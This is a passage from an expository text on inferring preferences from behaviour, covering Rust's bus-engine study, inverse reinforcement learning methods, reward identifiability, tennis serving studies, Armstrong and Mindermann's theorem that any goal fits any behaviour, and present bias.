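The procedure is "nested" because every step of the outer search requires solving the planning problem in full. With a discount factor of 0.9999, simple repetition in step 3 would take tens of thousands of rounds, so Rust used a version of Newton's method that needed only two. This took about a minute on an IBM PC. But the work grows quickly with the number of variables the manager considers. A second variable with 90 bands would raise the number of states from 90 to 8,100, and a third would raise it to 729,000.

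### What the bus study recovered

On the newer buses, the estimated price of an engine was 11.7 units of noise. As with the train commuters, choices alone could not show how large a unit was, but the company's figures put the price at $9,499, which makes each unit worth about $810. At that rate, Zurcher behaved as if monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, so that a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine cost $225 a month more to run than one with a new engine. On the buses from 1975, the increase per 5,000 miles was only $1.70. This difference explains why Zurcher had replaced engines in the newer buses 57,600 miles sooner on average, although those engines cost about a quarter more.

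These running costs include Zurcher's view of how much goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down, which was not in any ledger. Rust also had no repair bills or breakdown records, so he could estimate only the total.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. With linear running costs, a model with a discount factor of 0 fitted his decisions worse than one with a factor of 0.9999. The difference was significant at the 3 per cent level for the newer buses and at about 5 per cent for the older ones. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a replication, corrected some discrepancies in the data processing and obtained essentially the same significance levels.

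The test depends heavily on the assumption that costs rise in a straight line. When Rust let costs take any shape, both discount factors fitted the decisions equally well. The case against short-sightedness then rests on whether the costs it implies are plausible. By the same conversion into dollars, running costs would have to rise by about $126 a month for every 5,000 miles to explain the decisions of a manager who ignored the future. A bus with 300,000 miles would then cost over $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine. That is hard to believe, but this judgement relies on knowledge of buses, not on the replacement decisions.

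Rust had evidence that most such studies lack, because he could question the decision-maker, Zurcher, directly. Several cost formulas fitted the data about equally well but gave different predictions for engines with more than 300,000 miles, which were rare. Rust asked Zurcher which curve best described his behaviour. Zurcher chose those in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8 per cent, and Rust dropped the formulas that implied otherwise. Zurcher's answer helped because it was a different kind of data, but relying on it assumes that he had an accurate picture of his own habits.

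The weakest part of the model is conditional independence. Rust tested it by checking whether last month's decision helped predict this month's, which it shouldn't do once mileage is known. The assumption passed this test for the 1975 buses but clearly failed it for the newer ones. Rust suggested that lasting differences between individual buses might explain the failure.

### The Hotz-Miller shortcut

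Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way in 1993 to avoid solving the planning problem over and over. The logit formula can be turned around, so that observed choice frequencies give differences in value:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(s) = Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

The second equation holds for any action. It replaces the logarithm of a sum with a frequency the analyst can count, which makes the equation for *V* linear.

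In the simple bus company, suppose the analyst knows that the manager keeps a worn engine 78.8 per cent of the time but doesn't know the running cost *c* or the engine price *R*. The negative logarithm of 0.788 is 0.238, so *V* = −*c* + 0.9*V* + 0.238, which gives *V* = 2.38 − 10*c*. The log odds of replacing the engine are −1.31, and these must equal the difference in value between replacing and keeping:

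$$-1.31 = (-R + 0.81V) - (-c + 0.9V) = -R + 1.9c - 0.21$$

So *R* = 1.9*c* + 1.10. If the company's accounts show that an engine costs 3, the running cost must be 1, which the analyst has found without repeated guessing. Without the accounts, any pair of costs on that line would explain the manager's behaviour perfectly. This is an example of a general problem, which is that many reward functions fit the same choices.

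The method extends to larger problems when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as mileage and the number of replacements. The analyst solves one set of linear equations per feature, plus one for the shocks, and then fits an ordinary logit. The method loses precision, however, because the frequencies are noisy where observations are few. At very high mileages in Rust's data, the observed replacement rate jumped to 0 or 1 depending on what happened to a single bus, and the logarithm of 0 is infinite. In 2002 Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed using the first estimates to calculate smoother choice probabilities, then estimating again. Rawat and Rust note that if these repetitions converge, they give the same answer as a nested fixed point search that takes the transitions as given.

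### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but it is hard to write down a reward for scrambling an egg. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed in 2000 that a program could infer the reward from the behavior of someone who already does the task well. They also hoped the method would help explain how people and animals learn.

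Their algorithm searches for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by as wide a margin as possible. Brian Ziebart and colleagues later objected that this assumes the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the demonstrator may care about something missing from the analyst's list of features.

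Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian version (2007) allows for noise and applies Bayes' rule to whole reward functions. The likelihood is the logit formula, but *Q* is now the value of an action if every later choice is perfect. The model therefore describes someone who makes mistakes but plans as if they will make no more. In the simple bus company, the best plan without shocks is never to replace the engine, which costs 10 in total. Replacing it once costs 3 now and 8.1 later, a total of 11.1. The gap of 1.1 implies that the manager replaces a worn engine in 25 per cent of months, compared with 21 per cent under the soft Bellman equation.

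Ziebart and colleagues took a different approach in work published in 2008 and 2010. They describe behaviour by its average feature counts, such as how many minutes and sharp turns a driver's trips contain. Many policies would produce the same counts. Their method, maximum causal entropy, selects the most random of these policies, on the grounds that it assumes the least beyond what the demonstrations show. The solution is the logit formula combined with the soft Bellman equation, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The gradient, which shows how to change the weights *θ* to improve the fit, is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones:

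$$\nabla_\theta \log L = \underbrace{\mu_{\text{observed}}}_{\text{demonstrations}} - \underbrace{E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{current model}}$$

Here *f* lists the features of each state and action. Suppose bus records contain three engine replacements on average, after discounting, and the current model predicts four. The difference is −1, so the algorithm lowers the weight on replacements, which makes an engine more expensive in the model. It then solves the soft Bellman equation again, computes the new expected counts, and repeats until the expected counts match the observed ones. Rust used the same double loop. When Ziebart's team applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, the method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in trips the team had held back.

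Adversarial methods avoid solving the planning problem exactly, which is impossible for something like a robot with many joints. They train one neural network to act and another, the discriminator, to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. As the first network learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies, it behaves more like the expert. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's version (2016) produces good imitators, but the discriminator's score is tied to the environment it was trained in. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) split the score into a reward and a separate term for future value. They trained a simulated four-legged ant with each method and then disabled two of its legs. The imitator failed completely, but a program trained on the separated reward learned a new way to crawl.

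Fu and colleagues' guarantee that the separated reward is correct holds only if the environment is deterministic and the reward doesn't depend on actions, so it would not cover the bus study. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that even a perfectly trained discriminator of this kind learns only the expert's choice probabilities. Hotz and Miller start from the same probabilities, so the hard part in both cases is inferring the reward behind them.

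### The same equations with different meanings

The economic model assumes hidden shocks, and the maximum entropy model doesn't mention them, yet both lead to the same equations. To see why, suppose a person in some state chooses a probability *q* for each action, and wants a high average value but also likes to keep their behaviour random. They maximise

$$\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) - \sum_a q_a \log q_a$$

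where the second term is the entropy of the choice. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, makes each probability proportional to the exponential of *Q*. This is the logit formula. Putting these probabilities back into the expression gives the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, which is exactly the value that Rust's model obtains by averaging over Gumbel shocks. From there the soft Bellman equation follows as before.

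Kang proves that the two models match exactly if the shocks average zero and the entropy term has a weight of 1. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) had also shown this. Under these conditions, the same reward and discount factor produce the same behaviour in both models, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

The models still differ in how they explain why the manager sometimes replaces a worn engine and sometimes doesn't. Rust takes McFadden's view that the choices only look random to the analyst. In the maximum entropy model, the randomness either is something the person values or reflects the analyst's caution. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the randomness comes from the person's mistakes.

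This matters when someone acts on the result. Suppose the simple bus company replaces its manager with a program that follows the best fixed rule and never changes a worn engine. The program's decisions are worth −10, but identical replacement records are consistent with two different values for the manager's decisions. If the manager was responding to real information, those decisions were worth −7.62, and the company is now worse off by 2.38. If the same 21 per cent of replacements were random slips, the manager's decisions were worth only −11.96, and the company is better off by 1.96.

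### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, which used data from 110 million trips. The researchers treated each road segment as a state and each turn as an action, which gave about 200 million states. They inferred a reward for every segment, then recommended the route with the highest total reward. Learning rewards is practical here because one set works for every destination, whereas a policy would have to specify an action on every road for every destination.

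The model has 360 million parameters. Almost all of them are adjustments to individual road segments, and a small neural network handles general features such as distance, speed limit and road surface. The algorithm assumes that drivers weigh up all routes over a limited number of segments and take the best path after that. It is equivalent to the Bayesian method when the limit is one segment and to maximum entropy when there is no limit. In nine test cities, the algorithm with a ten-segment limit gave the best routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy.

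Barnes and colleagues report that route quality improved by 16 to 24 per cent over a system based on predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. These figures are the relative increase in the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the one the person drove. That share rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent for driving worldwide and, in the test cities only, from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent for mopeds and scooters. The average overlap between recommended and actual driving routes rose less, from 69 to 72 per cent. Compared with the next-best inverse reinforcement learning method, the gain in exact matches was only 0.4 per cent for driving and 0.2 per cent for two-wheelers. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning detailed rewards from trips, and very little from the new algorithm.

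It is less clear that these rewards represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Because the data showed people driving through, the model gave that segment a large positive reward. This reward corrects the map's error, which helps in recommending routes, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of what drivers like.

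The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, some of whom may have taken a route because the app suggested it. Barnes and colleagues accept that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences, because some of the routes it learns from are poor.

### Estimating without a model of what happens next

Rust could estimate transitions by counting odometer readings, and transitions in road networks are trivial because turning left reliably puts a driver on the road to the left. Transitions are much harder to model in other problems. For example, when someone reading a serialised novel decides after each chapter whether to continue, the next state includes the text of a chapter they haven't seen, and no one knows how to write down the probability of every possible next chapter.

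GLADIUS, an estimator introduced by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain in 2025, doesn't need those probabilities. It uses records of a state, an action and the state that followed to train a neural network for *Q* that predicts the choices while satisfying the soft Bellman equation. Satisfying the equation is difficult because it uses the average value of the possible next states, but each record shows only one of them. Suppose the next state is worth 8 or 12 with equal probability. The correct average is 10, but it differs from each outcome by 2, so its average squared error is 4. A network trained only to minimise this error would distort its estimates by bringing the values of the possible next states closer together.

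GLADIUS therefore trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state. It uses this network to estimate how much of the squared error comes from chance, and subtracts that part. The reward is then *Q* minus the second network's discounted prediction. Rawat and Rust report that the method provably converges to the right answer as training and data increase, if the networks are flexible enough to represent the true functions. The analyst must also know the reward of one action in every state, for example by assuming that giving up on the novel is worth zero.

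GLADIUS still assumes rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen next match what actually happens on average. Rust made the same assumption when he used odometer readings to represent Zurcher's expectations. If the manager of the simple bus company wrongly believes that replacement engines arrive already worn, the manager will replace engines in only 12 per cent of months. An analyst who assumes rational expectations and knows the running cost will then conclude that an engine costs 3.79 when it really costs 3.

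If analysts already know the reward, they can estimate beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants only to win the game. They then inferred from the direction of each serve how the players thought it would affect their chances of winning. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because those beliefs were distorted.

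## Why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

In the last section, we could not work out both the price of an engine and the cost of running a worn one just from how often the manager of the simple bus company replaces worn engines. This is the mildest of three problems. It arises even if people plan perfectly and know what to expect, because many different rewards would lead them to the same decisions. If their beliefs may be wrong, a strange decision can come from either a strange belief or a strange preference. And if they may also plan badly, any goal is compatible with any behaviour.

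### Different rewards, same decisions

Take any reward *r*, pick any number *h(s)* for each state, and define a new reward:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The new reward adds a bonus for the state the person is about to enter, and makes a deduction for that state a month later, once the person is there. Discounted to today, the deduction cancels the bonus. Over a whole sequence of decisions, only the deduction for the starting state remains, which the person's decisions cannot affect. Both rewards therefore lead to the same policy. Andrew Ng and colleagues described this in 1999 and called it potential-based reward shaping.

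Rawat and Rust explain that without further assumptions about rewards, choices can identify only the family of rewards related in this way, even when the analyst knows the discount factor and the transitions. Rust's bus study, for example, had 90 mileage bands and two actions, which makes 180 rewards, but the records supply only one number per band, the frequency of replacement. This leaves 90 numbers undetermined, which are the values of *h*.

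One member of the family requires no economics at all. Setting *h(s)* equal to *V(s)* gives

$$\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

so an analyst can calculate this reward by taking the logarithm of each choice frequency. In the soft Bellman equation, it gives every state a value of log 1, or zero, because the frequencies add up to 1. The future then never matters, and the logit formula returns the observed frequencies. The fit is perfect for any behaviour whatsoever. But the values stay at zero whatever the transitions are, so this reward also implies that people will keep choosing with the same frequencies however their environment changes.

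The bus company example shows when this causes trouble. The true costs are 1 a month to run a worn engine and 3 to buy a new one. The logarithms of the choice frequencies instead give a running cost of 0.24 and a price of 1.55. Another analyst assumes that running a worn engine costs nothing, and finds that a price of 1.10 then explains the replacements. All three pairs of values lie on the line *R* = 1.9*c* + 1.10 from the last section, where *R* is the price and *c* the running cost. Now suppose that the price rises by 1, or that a supplier introduces an engine with a 10 per cent chance of wearing out each month, instead of one that always wears out after a month.

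| Explanation | Running cost | Engine price | Replacements now | Price rises by 1 | Engines last longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 1 | 3 | 21% | 10% | 46% |
| Logarithms of choice frequencies | 0.24 | 1.55 | 21% | 10% | 21% |
| Running cost assumed to be zero | 0 | 1.10 | 21% | 10% | 14% |

The explanations predict the same response to the price rise, because adding the same amount to two rewards in one family leaves them differing only by shaping. They predict different responses to the longer-lasting engine because it changes the transitions. The real manager would replace worn engines more than twice as often, while the analyst who ignored running costs predicts less frequent replacement. In that analyst's model, a worn engine costs nothing and lets the manager respond to shocks, which a manager with a new engine cannot do in this example, so a longer-lasting engine looks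 like a disadvantage.

### Ways to narrow down the rewards

The usual remedy, which GLADIUS requires, is to assume the reward for one action in every state. Economists call this an anchor action. The assumption supplies exactly the missing numbers, so the other rewards can be calculated. It is fairly safe when the action is giving up on a serialised novel. But the analyst who set running costs to zero was also using an anchor action, and could not tell from the fit that the assumed value was wrong.

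An approximate anchor narrows the answer to a range. If trade magazines show that an engine costs between 2 and 4, the running cost must be between 0.47 and 1.53. The manager would then replace worn engines with the longer-lasting kind in 29 to 60 per cent of months. This range is wide, but it excludes both of the wrong predictions in the table.

Observing the same person in another environment can replace the anchor. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if their transitions differ enough. In the bus company, the manager's 46 per cent replacement rate with the longer-lasting engine would give a second line, *R* = 5.74*c* − 2.74, which crosses the first only at a running cost of 1 and a price of 3. The example fixes the constant by assuming that a new engine costs nothing to run. This method works only if the manager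 has the same preferences in both environments and understands how the new engine behaves. The engines must also differ substantially, because if the new one lasted only slightly longer, the lines would be almost parallel and a small error in either frequency would move the crossing point a long way.

Questions can help with a related ambiguity, between not caring about something and not attending to it. In an example from Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table moves the cup past a laptop at varying distances. The person may not mind how close the cup comes to the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In their model, behaviour depends only on the person's concern for each feature multiplied by their attention to it, so demonstrations can't separate the two. Their system looks for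 features that vary a lot between demonstrations and asks the person to demonstrate again with those features in mind.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, the reward it learned improved its movements by about 2 per cent of the possible range. When it only asked for more demonstrations, its movements became worse by about the same amount. However, Merker and colleagues had told participants in advance that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. The study therefore shows that asking about the right feature improves demonstrations, but not that the robot can recognise real indifference. Outside the laboratory, asking about the laptop might also make people careful about something they had never minded.

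Sometimes the analyst doesn't need to know the reward. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues showing that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data. These include the effect of a fixed price rise, but not the effect of a 10 per cent tax on engines, because the price to be taxed differs between those rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish between uses. Someone who only wants a machine to imitate a person can accept a false reward if it helps, but someone who wants to know the person's preferences cannot. Skalse and Abate expect some ambiguity always to remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

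### False beliefs or unusual tastes

These remedies assume that the analyst knows what people believe. A change in what someone expects can have the same effect on their choices as a change in what they want, so an analyst who is unsure of both may not be able to tell which one explains the choices.

A tennis player hitting a second serve loses the point if it misses. A bold serve has an 80 per cent chance of landing in and wins 65 per cent of the points when it does, or 52 per cent overall. A cautious serve has a 95 per cent chance of landing in and wins 52 per cent of the points when it does, or about 49 per cent overall. The player chooses the cautious serve. The player may want to win but think the bold serve lands in only 75 per cent of the time, which would make it slightly worse than the cautious one. Or the player may know the odds but enjoy winning long rallies. If rallies account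 for 22 of the 52 points won with the bold serve and 39 of the 49 won with the cautious one, valuing a rally win 20 per cent more than a quick one is enough to make the cautious serve the better choice.

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) resolves the ambiguity by assuming that players want only to win the service game (the run of points in which one player serves). It uses volunteers' records of professional matches to study whether players served to the opponent's left, right or body. Players mix these directions to stay unpredictable. If the mix is optimal, every direction must offer the same chance of winning the game, since otherwise the player should use the better one more often.

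For most of the ten pairings of top players in the main analysis, the chances of winning were not equal across serve directions. By always picking the best direction, Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent, as long as Djokovic didn't notice. He eventually would, so the researchers don't recommend it. The size of the gain also exaggerates how badly Nadal chose on each serve, because the scoring system magnifies small advantages. A player who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 will win 62 per cent of games.

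Anderson and colleagues then worked out what beliefs would make sense of the players' actual serves. The answer depended on how far ahead the players were assumed to plan. If they were trying to win the whole game, their beliefs had to be much too pessimistic. For example, the fitted beliefs implied that Nadal would win 64 per cent of his service games against Roger Federer, but he actually won 79 per cent. If players thought only about the current point, more realistic beliefs could explain their serves. This is why the researchers blamed the players' beliefs rather than their ability to plan.

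That conclusion depends on which model of planning is right, and the evidence was mixed. The model in which players think about the current point was best for four of the ten pairings. The model in which they think only about the current serve was best for three, and the whole-game model was best for one. A purely statistical description beat all three models for the other two pairings.

Researchers also dispute whether there is much error to explain. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to what optimal play predicts. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result mainly to analysing whole games instead of treating points as separate contests.

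In *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, Dupuy (2026) assumes that professional tennis players maximise perfectly, so any departure from the serve that wins most points reflects a preference rather than a mistake. On this assumption, 119 of 151 players valued winning a rally more than winning with an unreturned serve, and the difference was statistically significant for 76 of them. Without this preference, a player's expected prize money at the 2025 US Open would have been 13.5 per cent higher.

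As independent evidence, Dupuy notes that top players spend about 90 per cent of their training time on rallies. But they may train this way because rallies are hard to master. A player who overestimated the risk of missing would also serve just as cautiously as one who loved rallies. The two studies look at different decisions, the direction of a serve and its riskiness, so both could be right. Still, if players care how they win, the reward that Anderson's team treated as known is wrong. Showing players their own statistics could help separate the two explanations, because a player who had overestimated the risk should start serving more boldly, while one who enjoys rallies would have no reason to change.

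### Any goal fits any behaviour

The tennis studies each assume something about how players plan. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy *π*, so that *p(R)* = *π*. The observer knows the policy completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and has to work out *p* and *R*.

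Their theorem states that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* for which *p(R)* = *π*. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it is given.

Adding more environments, which helped with the bus manager, doesn't help here because this observer already knows what the person would do in all of them. The observer also has no safe compromise. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

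The planner in the proof ignores the reward, which hardly seems like planning, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give pairs in which the planner's choices depend on the reward. Here are their three "degenerate" pairs, applied to the pantry owner who finishes every open bag of crisps.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces *π* | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts out of pure habit |
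| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what *π* prescribes, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what *π* prescribes, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do, and always picks the worst option |

All three predict the owner's behaviour perfectly. The reversal in the last row works for any pair of planner *p* and reward function *R*. The reversed planner −*p* treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*. If an account in which the owner wants few crisps and sometimes gives in to temptation predicts the behaviour, so does one in which every preference is reversed and the owner plans backwards. A pantry that adopted the second account would try to give the owner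 the opposite of what they want.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists also have endless theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour won't identify the person's goal. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

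1. Anyone with a program for a planner and a reward can obtain the policy by adding a short instruction to run one on the other. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. Each degenerate pair needs only the program for the policy and a few extra lines, such as "give a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes". So these pairs are almost as short as any pair can be.
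3. The reversed version of a sensible pair needs only the sensible pair and two minus signs, so its length is about the same.

A sensible pair probably has to be longer than the degenerate ones, because it must describe people's errors in detail. For instance, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that treats this as an error needs the size of the effect in each case. It also needs to specify which behaviour counts as an error, which the policy doesn't do. Suppose the degenerate pairs each add 100 bits to the program for the policy and the sensible pair adds 1,000. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the odds against the sensible pair are 2^900 to 1 when compared with any one of the degenerate pairs.

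The theorem and the three pairs are proved outright, but steps 2 and 3 are proved only for programming languages in which short programs can perform a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages reasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Someone who already knew the sensible pair could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for that pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer, but only because the inventor had built it into the language.

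Pairs with descriptions of about the same length can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves the probability, a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one, so the extra bits needed to write two minus signs could favour the sensible pair over its reverse. But a language could favour the reverse if its command for finding the smallest number were slightly shorter than its command for finding the largest. It would be odd if what someone wants depended on the length of a command.

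The claim that sensible pairs are longer than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has yet found a simple rule for separating goals from errors. This evidence is suggestive at best. But their main conclusion does not depend on the conjecture, because if the sensible pair were as short as the degenerate ones, simplicity would still give no reason to choose it.

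Other definitions of simplicity don't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate pairs about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes them, but it allows hybrids that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

### The assumptions people already share

People are in the same position as the observer in the theorem, yet they constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and their judgements often agree. For example, almost nobody thinks that shoppers who pay more after seeing an irrelevant high number do so because they like high numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. These are the normative assumptions introduced at the start.

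No behaviour can show that such an assumption is false, so people can only ask whether they accept what it implies. The assumption that people rarely choose the opposite of what they want rules out the reversed pairs. If we assume that an irrelevant number does not change what a bottle of wine is worth, the shoppers' behaviour counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions would be enough for a program to learn the rest from data.

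People only partly agree about what is rational. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If a program took its assumptions about rationality from these participants, those assumptions would depend on who was asked and when.

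Manipulation raises the same difficulty. Suppose a misleading advert makes people buy a product they would otherwise ignore. One explanation is that the advert gave them a new preference and they are acting on it sensibly. Another is that their preferences are the same and the advert interfered with their planning. Both explanations predict the purchase, so a company that wants to avoid manipulating its customers needs a normative assumption to define manipulation.

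Speech is also behaviour, so it does not reveal the goal by itself either. If the pantry owner finishes the crisps and says, "I wish I hadn't eaten those," the owner may still love crisps and also enjoy complaining. The remark becomes evidence only if we assume that people usually mean what they say about their regrets. With that assumption, simplicity again helps us choose between explanations. Someone who did the opposite of what they wanted when eating but spoke accurately about it would need one planner for eating and another for talking, while the sensible account needs only one.

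People do not always mean what they say. A guest may praise a present they plan to give away, and some people regret every choice they make. What people say can be inaccurate even when they have no obvious motive to mislead. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), college players named the spot they were aiming at before they served. These targets were riskier than those that would have won the most points, but the players' serves were centred on safer spots, much closer to the best targets. Someone who relied on what the players said would have thought them more reckless than they were.

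One could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing as if he has it. Alice stays in the game. She may want Bob's money and be relying on the low odds that he has that pair. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has it. Her action is the same whether she wants to win the hand or lose it.

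If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. This would settle the matter only if we knew that a variable called "chance of winning" really represented that chance. With a human Alice, we would have to find the equivalent variables in her brain. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards would be easier, since she couldn't be mistaken about who will win. But that test also relies on the normative assumption that Alice tries to get what she wants.

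## Building known human errors into the model

Inferring a person's goals from their behaviour requires some assumption about how people plan, but researchers don't have to assume that people plan well. Psychologists have documented many specific mistakes. Researchers can describe some of these with a number, which they include in the forward model and estimate along with the person's preferences.

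### Present bias as a parameter

Suppose a snack gives someone 6 units of pleasure now and costs them 8 units later, in regret and poorer health. Present bias is the kind of impatience described in the first section, and economists model it by multiplying all later utilities by a present-bias factor *b*:

$$U = u_0 + b\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta^t u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility *t* days from now and *β* is the ordinary discount factor. (Economists usually write *β* for the present-bias factor and *δ* for the discount factor.) Someone with no present bias has *b* = 1.

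Let *b* be 0.7, and set *β* to 1 to leave out ordinary discounting. With the snack in front of them, the person compares a pleasure of 6 with a later cost discounted to 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and eats it. The day before, both the pleasure and the cost lay in the future, so the snack was worth 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4 and the person would have refused it.

Suppose the person's choices also have logit noise of size 1, and an analyst knows that the pleasure is worth 6. The person eats an available snack 60 per cent of the time, but orders one for the next day only 20 per cent of the time. If the analyst assumes rational choice, they will infer from the eating that the later cost is 5.6, which would mean the snack does more good than harm. From the orders, they will infer a cost of 7.4. These estimates are inconsistent, and both are wrong.

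With a present-bias factor *b* in the model, one cost *c* explains both frequencies. The eating frequency gives 6 − *bc* = 0.4, and the order frequency gives *b*(6 − *c*) = −1.4. So *bc* is 5.6 and 6*b* is 4.2, which makes the factor 0.7 and the cost 8. Finding both values requires data on both kinds of choice. The model also treats the change of mind as an error, which is a normative assumption, since someone who was hungrier than they expected could produce the same figures.

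Procrastination shows the same contrast over a longer period. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational person would do it at once or not at all, because waiting only makes the task late. After six days of waiting, a noisy-rational model assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person does it, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the model can explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour.

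A model that allows for present bias never rules out that a person who puts off a task cares about it. Suppose the effort of doing the task counts as 1 and *b* is 0.7. The same effort tomorrow always counts as only 0.7, so the person keeps putting it off. On the last day they can't postpone it again, and they do it only if 0.7 times the reward exceeds 1. Finishing therefore implies that the task is worth more than 1.43 to them.

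### How strong present bias is

An analyst who sees only impulsive choices, such as late-night snacking or scrolling, can't estimate the factor from two frequencies as above, but might borrow a value from experiments. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles. In these experiments, participants divide a reward between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. Present-biased participants take more of it at the earlier date when that date is today than when both dates are in the future.

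Imai and colleagues found present bias on average, but the estimates varied widely, mainly by whether the reward was money. They also found signs that researchers were somewhat more likely to report results showing present bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, corrected for this selective reporting and estimated an average factor of 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Among these other rewards, present bias was weaker for effort than for things people consume. Money may show less bias because people don't have to spend it on the day they receive it.

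The factor the analyst assumes can reverse the conclusion about the snack. If the person eats it 60 per cent of the time, *bc* is 5.6, so the inferred cost is 5.6 divided by that factor.

| Assumed factor | Source | Inferred later cost | Pleasure minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rational choice | 5.60 | +0.40 |
| 0.938 | Average for money | 5.97 | +0.03 |
| 0.857 | Upper limit for other rewards | 6.53 | −0.53 |
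| 0.750 | Average for other rewards | 7.47 | −1.47 |
| 0.643 | Lower limit for other rewards | 8.71 | −2.71 |

An analyst who used the figure for money would conclude that the snack is harmless. Every value in the interval for other rewards implies that it is harmful, though the size of the harm varies fivefold across that interval. These intervals also describe the average person, and individuals vary more widely than the intervals do.

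### What people expect of themselves

Two people with the same present bias can behave differently if only one of them anticipates it. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Joining gives a reward of −1, the workout that follows gives −16, and the benefits, one step after the workout, give 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, so a reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its value.

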